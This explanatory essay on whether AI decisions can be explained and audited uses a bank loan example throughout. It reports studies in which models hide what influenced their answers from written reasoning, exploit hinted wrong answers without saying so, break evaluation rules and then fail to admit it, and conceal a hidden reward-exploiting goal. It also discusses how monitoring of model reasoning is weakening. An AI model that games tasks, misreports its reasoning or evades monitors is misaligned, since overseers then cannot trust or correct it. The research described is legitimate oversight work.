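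Everything on the screen was true, but Correll and colleagues had chosen details that would not expose the model and had deliberately left out feature-importance scores, which would have. Their experiment therefore does not test LIME or SHAP, but it suggests how much unearned trust a seller could gain with accurate statements alone. The form of an explanation can have a similar effect. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Lünich and Keller in which students thought decisions were fairer when a simple decision tree explained them than when the explanation was more complex, although the decisions were equally biased.

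Explanations that do show what the model relied on have had mixed effects. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations listing the features behind a recommendation changed how fair people thought the AI was, which was related to how readily they followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

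A more direct approach is to show people how a system treats whole groups. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a dashboard showing four measures of fairness for a program that suggests job vacancies. The candidates were invented, and the researchers had built biases by age, gender and language fluency into the data. They asked 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers to choose a characteristic, such as age, and name the group that the program treated worst. Forty-two of the 70 named the correct group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the characteristic ("gender") instead of the group.

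The typical participant scored 43% on a test of how the dashboard worked. People with higher scores were no more likely to find the right group, but those who spent longer on the task were. Participants' confidence in their own understanding depended more on whether they had come across fairness measures before than on their test scores. The study had no comparison group without the dashboard, so it can't show how much the dashboard helped. The results suggest that people can identify which group fares worst without being able to explain what the number means. A bank would need someone who can do both before deciding whether to change its model.

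Daish and colleagues had a better result. They asked 48 people with no legal training to grant or deny parole to offenders. Each participant made decisions without help, with an AI's recommendations, and with both recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. To isolate the participants' own prejudice, the researchers gave the same criminal record to a white woman, a white man, a Black woman and a Black man, so differences in parole rates between groups could not come from the records.

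With the charts, participants' decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than their unaided decisions. But the improvement over recommendations alone was only marginal, so the balanced recommendations may explain much of the reduction in bias. The bias figures were random numbers, so participants could not have used them to detect a real bias in the AI. Any benefit from the figures probably came from the reminder that bias was possible.

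### Knowing what to change

An applicant who wants a different decision has to predict what the model would do with a different application. Researchers can test whether explanations help with this by asking people to predict a model's outputs before and after they see the explanations.

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) tested three ways of explaining software that guesses whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Participants who saw SHAP explanations or anchor rules became slightly better at predicting the software's guesses, but the gains could have been due to chance. Those who saw LIME explanations became 13% worse, yet participants rated LIME the most useful of the three methods.

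Evidence from lending is thinner. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts assessed explanations of credit decisions against the GDPR's requirements. One expert found the SHAP plot "too difficult for me", and two thought such plots might mislead. The experts considered SHAP only partly suitable for customers who want to contest a decision, though it does show them where to ask further questions. Contesting a decision is easier for customers than reversing it through their own efforts, since they can object to a refusal without understanding the explanation.

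Counterfactual explanations should do better here, because they leave the applicant less to predict. In Haag's meta-analysis, however, performance did not differ significantly between explanations that listed features, gave a counterfactual or showed similar examples. But those experiments measured how well people made decisions with an AI's help, which is a different task from changing one's own circumstances to get a favourable result from a model.

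### What professionals ask for

Perhaps people make poor use of explanations partly because they want something else. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, many of them in defence and intelligence. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Just three said outright that they wanted to know how the AI works.

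Most of them still wanted to know what data had gone into the system and whether those data suited the job. They wanted to see unusual cases where it might fail, and several preferred to "poke around", changing the inputs to see what happened. When written explanations fell short, they looked for a developer to talk to. Many were more concerned with explaining the system to somebody else, such as a client or a commander, than with understanding it themselves. Eleven said that they or others sometimes need to go into the technical details.

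All the interviewees had postgraduate degrees, and Hoffman and colleagues asked them about tools they worked with, not decisions made about them. Their answers therefore apply more to the bank's risk manager than to the refused applicant. The risk manager could reasonably ask the seller for a test version of the model and a list of known failures before asking for SHAP values.

### When explanations have helped

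Some experiments have found clear benefits. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations. Those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made a series of predictions, with rewards for doing well, and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who were first given an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own abilities more accurately, so they delegated more often and more effectively.

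Whether explanations help also depends on how much effort it takes to check them. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* lists the drawbacks and benefits of engaging with an AI among the factors that affect whether people rely on it too much or too little. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task themselves, people have little reason to check it.

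These results suggest that explanations help when a wrong output comes with an explanation that the reader can easily see is wrong. Suppose the bank's model recommends a refusal and the explanation lists "monthly income of €900" as the main reason. If someone typed 900 instead of 1,900, the loan officer can find the mistake in a minute by checking a payslip. Now suppose the reason is "short credit history". The applicant does have a short history, but the model penalises it far too heavily for people who have recently moved to the country. The officer would see the same reason if the penalty were justified, and could discover the error only by studying the repayment records of many similar borrowers.

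The medical students mostly could not tell from GPT-4's reasons whether its advice was right, because the reasons sounded plausible either way. A student who could easily have spotted the bad reasons would hardly have needed the advice. The experts who delegated well had learned something about the AI in general and could compare that with what they knew about themselves, so they did not have to judge each output from its explanation.

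This account fits the evidence. It would also explain why Haag found no difference between types of explanation, since a list of features or a counterfactual can be easy to check in one case and impossible in another. But the account comes from comparing studies with different tasks and participants. To confirm it for loan decisions, researchers would need to vary how easy explanations are to check within a single experiment.

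Organisations can also affect whether people check an AI's output. The healthcare review links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found very reassuring. Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above some threshold, and calculate that this would be worth 25–40% more than always showing them. This only works if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, which a hospital would have to test first. A warning that the AI makes mistakes is simpler, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's biases.

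## Can large language models be explained from outside?

The medical students who misjudged GPT-4's advice were reading reasons that GPT-4 had written. Those reasons were fluent, but they may not have described how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis.

An outsider who wants to know how a language model arrived at an answer has two main kinds of evidence: what the model writes about itself and measurements of its internal activity. Both can reveal things that feature scores miss, but neither yet gives a complete account of even a short answer.

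### Why feature scores suit language models poorly

A credit model takes a fixed list of features and returns one number. A language model takes a text of any length and writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one.

Suppose the bank uses a language model to read an applicant's letter, bank statements and the staff notes on file, and to recommend a decision. A full set of feature scores would give each token in the reply a separate score for every token before it. If the file has 2,000 tokens and the reply has 300, that makes almost 645,000 numbers, more than anyone could read.

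The scores would also be hard to interpret. LIME and SHAP remove or replace parts of the input, but a word's meaning depends heavily on the words around it. If the applicant wrote "I have never missed a payment", deleting "never" reverses the meaning, and deleting "missed" leaves a sentence that no applicant would write. The model's response to that sentence may be poor evidence of how it handled the original.

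Feature scores also leave out anything that isn't in the input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Feature scores could show that "capital" and "Dallas" contributed to the answer, but not that it also depended on an internal step representing Texas, a word that isn't in the sentence.

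Scores work better for larger pieces of text. If the bank treats each of the five documents in the file as one feature and measures how often the model recommends refusal, it only has to test 32 combinations of documents. The result could show that a staff note mattered more than the bank statements, but not how the model interpreted either.

### What a model writes when someone asks it to explain

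The simplest way to get more detail is to ask the model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The internal activity they traced followed a different method. One route estimated the sum at roughly 92. A parallel route worked out the last digit from what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two routes combined to give 95. The same components were active when the researchers traced the answer in the longer conversation that included the request for an explanation.

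Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason for the mismatch. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. Nothing in this process forces the explanation to match the calculation.

The model's account would mislead anyone trying to predict its mistakes, even though every step of the schoolbook method it describes is correct. A person who forgets to carry gets an answer that is 10 too low, and only when there is something to carry. If the model's rough estimate were off, its answer could presumably be 10 too high or too low on any sum.

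This is one example from a small model released in 2024, so it can't show how common such mismatches are. Tests of newer models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, give some idea of how common they are for a different kind of question. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five leading models in the tests sometimes broke the rules of their task. When the testers asked afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The testers had other evidence of what happened, which a refused applicant would not have.

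### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is more plausibly an explanation than an account written afterwards, because the model can use it in reaching its answer. Once the model has written "monthly debts are 60% of income", that figure becomes input for everything it writes next and can affect the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading this text for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

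But the text may leave out something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in two models that write long chains of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. The six kinds of hint included an opinion attributed to a professor and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When adding the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

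When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and R1's in 39%. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, since reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. It learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six settings, it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time, and it often argued for the wrong answer on other grounds.

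In the loan file, the equivalent of a hint might be a staff note reading "branch manager thinks we should decline". The model could recommend refusal because of the note but write a page of reasoning that discusses only debts and income. A reader could not tell from that page alone that the note had been left out.

The experiment is a hard test in one respect, because following a hint takes so little work that the model has no need to write about it. A long calculation is different, since the model may be unable to do it without writing down the steps. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (what steps it took). Chen and colleagues tested influence. A chain of thought that often fails to show what influenced an answer could still show reliably whether the model worked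 out the applicant's debt ratio. But monitoring can fail even when the model needs its written reasoning, as the paper's title indicates.

Anthropic compared Claude's written reasoning with its internal activity and found both matches and mismatches. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its reasoning mentioned the square root of 64, and its internal activity included a corresponding step. For the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but Anthropic found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it. The missing calculation is weaker evidence of a mismatch than the backward reasoning, because Anthropic's method detects only part of what happens inside the model and could have missed the calculation.

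### How revealing is written reasoning in late 2026?

Chen and colleagues tested models from early 2025. More recent research, which relies mostly on indirect measures, suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examined how much a model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. An increase in either would make the written reasoning a worse basis for judging the model.

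Researchers measure how well a model predicts text with perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it writes, as can training on text produced by other models. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover's blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity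 and calls on all leading developers to publish their own figures.

These findings weaken the main argument for trusting written reasoning, which was that the model needed the text to reach its answer. They don't show that written reasoning has become false, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them out accurately.

AISI tests leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), it reports that many of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

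Developers could at least report how far a model's written reasoning can be relied on. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes five conditions that must all hold for reasoning to be useful to a monitor, with a published indicator for each. The conditions form a chain, and the last is that the monitor recognises harmful behaviour when the reasoning reveals it. If several indicators show a problem, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. A bank could use these indicators to decide how far to rely on a model's reasoning in general, but they would not show whether the reasoning about one applicant was complete.

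The decline may also be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when reading its reasoning reduces uncertainty about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less revealing, and monitoring improved in all three. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been altered in this way.

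This training changes the model, so it isn't external explanation. Reasoning can also meet the training objective while leaving out the real cause of a decision. In the loan example, reasoning that discusses only debts and ends with "therefore refuse" lets a reader predict the recommendation perfectly, even if the branch manager's note decided it.

### Looking at the internal activity

If the model's own words can leave out the real cause, an alternative is to examine what happens inside the model. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, concluded that methods for doing this might one day replace or outperform reading the chain of thought, but did not yet match it.

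A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These lists often have thousands of entries. Anyone with the weights can record the numbers, but it is hard to work out what they mean and which of them affected the answer.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that researchers often draw conclusions their evidence can't support. They sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Applied to the loan model, the levels are:

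1. **Association:** Does a certain pattern of activity tend to appear when the model recommends refusal?
2. **Intervention:** If someone alters that pattern, does the model recommend refusal more or less often?
3. **Counterfactual:** Would the model have approved this particular applicant if the pattern had been different?

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Why a model produced a particular output is usually a third-level question, but most methods supply evidence at the first or second level.

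### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one chosen concept from the activations. To build one for refusal, a researcher would:

1. collect prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers,
2. run them through the model and record the activations at one layer,
3. fit a simple formula that predicts refusal from those activations, and
4. test it on prompts that played no part in fitting it.

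The formula is often a weighted sum, like the one in a traditional credit score. If a is the list of activations, the probe's estimate of the probability of refusal is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

where fitting determines the weights w and the constant b.

Researchers have used probes since the mid-2010s and found a great deal of information in activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early work that looked for grammatical categories, the roles words play in a sentence, and sentence length.

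A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues would accept the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both that layer's activations and the decision. A probe might also recover an applicant's nationality from the loan model's activations because the file mentions it, even if nationality had no effect on the recommendation. Another problem is that the probe may partly learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. One safeguard is to train an identical probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, the original probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

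Once built, probes take little compute to run and can check every output. But each one covers a single concept that a researcher thought to look for and leaves the rest of the computation unexplained.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts in a model without anyone choosing them in advance. Researchers developed the method because a single neuron (one of the model's small computing units) often seemed to respond to unrelated things.

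A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Two neurons are enough to represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The concepts can be told apart as long as they rarely occur together. But someone who looks only at the first neuron will see it react to all three.

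A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from many recorded activations. It converts each list of activations a into a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from those few active features. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where â is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. The analyst chooses λ to balance the two. Someone, often another language model, then reads passages of text that activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "late payments".

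Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights. Many of these features correspond to things people recognise, such as specific phrases, plans and sentiments.

Recognisable features, however, aren't necessarily the ones the model uses. Joshi and colleagues point out that the training finds one economical description of the activations, and others might be equally good. A label that correctly predicts when a feature will be active doesn't establish what the feature does. In one study they cite, automatic labels scored well even on random structure. Barez and colleagues list known faults, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that differ when researchers repeat the training from another random start.

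The difference between a and â also remains unexplained. Even a perfect reconstruction would describe only what is represented at one point in the model, not how the model arrived at it or used it.

### Can single neurons be understood?

Some neurons can be understood without any reconstruction. Barez and colleagues describe work from the mid-2010s in which researchers inspected individual neurons in earlier language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But Lindsey and colleagues think neurons typically perform several seemingly unrelated functions, so they study features instead.

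How mixed a neuron looks depends partly on whether positive and negative activity count separately. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron seems to mix football and cooking, but it is positive only for football and negative only for cooking. The first neuron is harder to interpret because its negative values could mean either topic.

If most neurons turned out to be readable in this way, researchers could study them directly instead of studying an imperfect reconstruction, which would remove one source of error. That alone wouldn't explain why a model gave a particular answer, because researchers would also need to know how a great many neurons combined to produce the word "refuse".

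### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace that combination. Lindsey and colleagues used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the addition example. They worked in five stages:

1. They trained a substitute for part of the model, replacing its neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret.
2. For each prompt, they added correction terms wherever the substitute's activity differed from the original's.
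3. They calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the next token, which gave them a graph.
4. They removed the parts of the graph with little effect, then labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand.
5. They suppressed or replaced groups of features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

In the Dallas example, the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas and then, together with features for "capital", to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Such interventions can also be used to control a model, but here they were evidence that the Texas step was real. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account was correct but incomplete.

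An explanation can be true but incomplete, and so give the wrong impression of which cause was strongest. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the system that scored its answers. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked. One of the biases favoured chocolate in recipes, and when asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph contained features for the biases, and suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables", but their contribution was fairly weak. Stronger support for "Chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features, which training had apparently linked to chocolate directly.

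Much of the computation remains unexplained even in the successful cases. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given. These patterns determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, so the method can't show why the model used one part of the prompt and not another. Nobody can interpret the correction terms. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the method finds no problem, they consider that very modest evidence that none exists.

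The work was also slow. In 2025 Anthropic said it took a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words, and each graph explains a single token of output. At one hour per token, explaining a 300-token reply would take one person about eight weeks. The bank might need only the graph for the word "refuse". But if the model had reasoned in writing first, that graph would probably lead back to the reasoning, and the analyst would have to trace that too.

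### Descriptions of activations in words

Newer methods use a language model to interpret activations. The researcher records one model's activations while it processes a text, inserts them into a second model in place of some of its own, and asks the second model a question about them, such as "What is this text about?" The second model can be a copy of the first. Barez and colleagues cover Patchscopes, which use an existing model as it is, and LatentQA, which trains a model for the task.

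Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced LatentQA and tested it on questions with known answers, such as what hidden instructions a model had received. It did better than the probes they compared it with. It is also more flexible than a probe, since one trained explainer can answer many questions in full sentences.

The drawback is that the explainer can add information from its own training. Suppose a researcher gives it activations from the Dallas prompt, and it outputs that the text concerns Texas. It could produce the same output whether the first model had represented Texas at that point or only Dallas, because the explainer has also learned that Dallas is in Texas. The explainer is also a language model whose computation nobody fully understands, and its output doesn't show how much of the first model's activity it has left out.

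### What could a deployer or an applicant obtain?

The bank can ask any commercial model to explain its recommendation and can save the reply. Access to the chain of thought depends on the seller. *Beyond Training* (2026) recorded what three large developers offered in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning and a count of the tokens it used, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic showed the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings, and some models showed nothing by default. Google displayed the thinking process in its developer console.

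A summary of the reasoning adds further uncertainty. One written by a model may omit a detail of the original, and the customer can't compare the two.

Probes, sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation explainers all need the model's activations, and the first three are usually not much use without the weights too. Sellers of closed models don't normally provide either. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has both. For example, it could build a probe to flag recommendations made while the model was representing an applicant's nationality. The bank would need specialist staff, and would still have to establish that the nationality affected the recommendation.

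The applicant is in a weaker position than the bank and usually sees only what the bank passes on. This may be the model's own explanation, which is the easiest of these explanations to obtain but has some of the weakest evidence behind it.

It is possible to test a suspected cause without looking inside the model. Chen and colleagues tested whether a hint mattered by comparing answers with and without it, and a bank can do the same with the branch manager's note. Because the model's output is partly random, the bank might run the file 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If the model recommends refusal 90 times with the note and 30 times without, at most about 30 of those 90 refusals would have happened anyway, so the note was decisive in at least about two thirds of them.

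The bank still wouldn't know whether the note changed the outcome for this applicant. But it could truthfully say that the note made refusal much more likely, which the model's chain of thought might never have mentioned. The test works on any commercial model as long as the bank has kept the file and the seller still offers the same version. Someone also has to suspect the note. The chain of thought may help if it mentions the note; otherwise, the bank would have to test each document in turn.

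## Who can check that an explanation is true?

If a bank suspects that a branch manager's note led its language model to refuse a loan, it can run the model with and without the note. The refused applicant can't run this test and has to trust the bank's report. The bank may cite high debts rather than the manager's bad feeling about the applicant, because debts invite fewer complaints.

Most explanations of AI systems involve this conflict of interest, because the company that built or used the system usually writes them. How well outsiders can check an explanation depends on how much of the system they can see, and their findings help others only if they are allowed to publish them.

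### When explanation takes the place of disclosure

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada argue in *Reclaiming transparency* (2022) that letting the party under scrutiny write the account changes what transparency means. In the original sense, which they call disclosure, outsiders get the material itself, such as minutes, transcripts or datasets. In the newer sense, which they call communication, whoever holds the material describes it and decides what to include. For example, a regulator who obtains the scoring model and the applicant's file is relying on disclosure, while an applicant who reads a refusal letter is relying on communication.

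They argue that debates about AI still use the word "transparency" but now mean communication instead of disclosure. Nobody outside the company checks whether the resulting account is accurate. Once an explanation counts as transparency, opening the black box seems unnecessary, so companies can more easily keep everything else secret.

One example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. When victims challenged the system, officials said they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and some reportedly justified decisions by saying "because the algorithm said so". Asking those officials for a better explanation would have achieved little, since they couldn't see what the algorithm had used either.

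Busuioc and colleagues accept that raw records are harder to read than a summary and that disclosure alone doesn't hold anyone to account. Somebody still has to study the material, ask questions and impose consequences. But journalists, academics and campaign groups can do some of this on behalf of people who lack the time or training.

Their contrast fits a neural network less well than the minutes of a meeting. Anyone can read minutes, but model weights must be interpreted, so some explanation is unavoidable. Their point about control still holds, because an outsider with the weights can write a rival explanation. They were also discussing a draft of the AI Act. Article 13 of the final version requires a seller's instructions to be correct, but that duty doesn't give the buyer a way to check them.

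### Choosing among defensible explanations

A company can mislead people without writing anything false. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. The provider wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the recipient nor an examiner can contest. A complicated model has no single correct explanation, so the provider can choose among many.

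Suppose one method lists "short time at current address" as the main reason for a refusal and another lists "high debts". Citing the address might prompt a complaint that the model disadvantages recent immigrants, so the bank adopts the method that puts debts first. Both methods are standard, and an examiner who repeated the bank's calculation would get the same result. Such disagreements are common, as the earlier comparisons of LIME and SHAP showed.

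Bordt and colleagues argue that providers have this freedom even if they make no effort to exploit a particular method. They also point out that an algorithm represents the world coarsely and incompletely, which limits the reasons an explanation can mention. If a model records only "missed payment", neither the model nor an explanation of it can take account of the applicant's month in hospital.

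A regulator could make the bank name its explanation method and settings before it decides any applications. The bank could then no longer choose the most convenient explanation for each complaint, although it could still pick a method that tends to suit it. This wouldn't stop outright dishonesty, and researchers have shown that providers can manipulate explanations.

### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

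Refused applicants might try to check a bank's explanations by pooling their letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out when this can succeed. The auditor, who could be a regulator or a group of applicants, sees only a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation each received.

In this framework, an explanation for applicant x consists of a region R of similar applicants and a simple rule g that should match the model f within that region. For example, the bank might write to x that it refuses everyone with an income below €2,000 and more than three credit cards. The region contains everyone who fits that description, and the rule is "refuse". The auditor checks what happened to the other people in the region.

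The error of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor chooses the largest acceptable error, γ, and estimates what share of all explanations reach or exceed it:

L = P[ P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R ) ≥ γ ]

The inner probability is the error of one explanation, and the outer one runs over all applicants.

The auditor may struggle to find enough people in each region. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 decisions, and each condition in a rule applies to half of all applicants, independently of the others. About 2,500 people will fit a rule with two conditions, but only about ten will fit a rule with ten. A rule with 30 conditions covers roughly one person in a billion, so the sample will probably include nobody it covers except the applicant who received it. The auditor then couldn't tell from the sample if the bank had made the explanation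 up.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditing procedure that splits the sample in two and uses one half to test the explanations in the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, it needs about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

decisions. Here λ is the share of the population in the smallest region, ε₁ is the leeway around the error limit and ε₂ is the acceptable inaccuracy in the final estimate. With γ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 0.05, the formula gives about 40,000 decisions if the smallest region holds one applicant in a hundred, and about 400 million if it holds one in a million. They also prove that no other procedure can always do much better when the regions are small.

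They also construct an artificial population in which any straight-line explanation of certain individuals either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than one person in a billion. They designed the example to be hard for straight-line explanations, but they expect a similar problem with real images, where an explanation often fits only the image it came from.

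Rules for simple tables of data are easier to check, because the anchors method tries to make each rule cover as many people as possible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's conclusion that groups of users can never audit explanations therefore applies to complicated models with many features. A group with enough letters could audit anchor rules for a credit scorecard with six factors.

Such a group can disprove an explanation more easily than confirm it. One approved applicant with a low income and four credit cards would refute the rule in the example, provided the bank used the same model for both people. If the group finds no such applicant, the rule may be true but still misleading. The bank might refuse everyone who fits the rule, but do so because of where they live.

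This framework doesn't cover SHAP values because they don't specify a region or a rule. The group could check that an applicant's values add up to the difference between their score and the average, but invented values could add up correctly too.

Later work by the same research group suggests a partial remedy. Günther and colleagues showed that explanations can become informative if the provider guarantees a region in which they hold. The guarantee also helps an auditor, who can test it on other people in the region, and a wider region includes more of them. A regulator could ask banks to state the region and how many past applicants fell within it. Günther and colleagues leave open whether such additions will make explanations good enough for auditing or whether auditors should abandon these methods.

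### What more access would allow

An auditor could learn more with better access to the system or the company.

| Access | What an auditor could discover | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Another applicant whose result contradicts the stated reason | A false explanation that covers almost nobody else |
| Confidential disclosure to a court or regulator | A mismatch between the explanation and the formula or records | Anything the company left out of the file |
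| Model internals | A stated reason that has no effect on the score | Whether this version of the model made the decision |
| A place inside the company | Incidents, internal doubts, evidence missing from public reports | Material that is off limits, or that nobody has time to read |

Auditors who see only outputs can check an explanation much better if they can choose the inputs. They can invent a thousand applicants who fit the rule and run each one through the model, instead of waiting for real ones to apply. To do this, they need the bank's permission and some assurance that the model they are testing is the one the bank uses.

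Confidential disclosure, the approach taken in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, lets a judge compare the explanation with the formula. But Busuioc and colleagues criticise this kind of disclosure because it divides people into insiders and outsiders. If the judge misunderstands the formula, no journalist or academic can point out the mistake.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no solution except giving an auditor more access to the model, such as its full specification or training data, but they don't say what access would be enough. With a credit model's full specification, an auditor could recompute any explanation and test it on as many invented applicants as needed. An auditor would gain less from a large language model's specification, because even the model's developers can explain only part of what it does.

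### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Evaluators have had the broadest access so far at companies that develop advanced language models. They check the companies' accounts of how risky their own models are, rather than the reasons given to individual applicants. These accounts involve the same conflict of interest on a larger scale.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

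Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Most evaluators will have weaker rights. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Under those terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

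CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried the findings could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more open as its negotiations went on.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison and argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

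Anthropic's terms, published a month after Gyges wrote, answer part of this criticism. An evaluator that can publish without approval can embarrass a company even if it can't give orders. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they evaluate, although that rule doesn't cover friendships. The objection about authority remains, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its supervisor or ask it to leave. CNA reports that experts have raised the same concern about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

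### What access revealed at Anthropic

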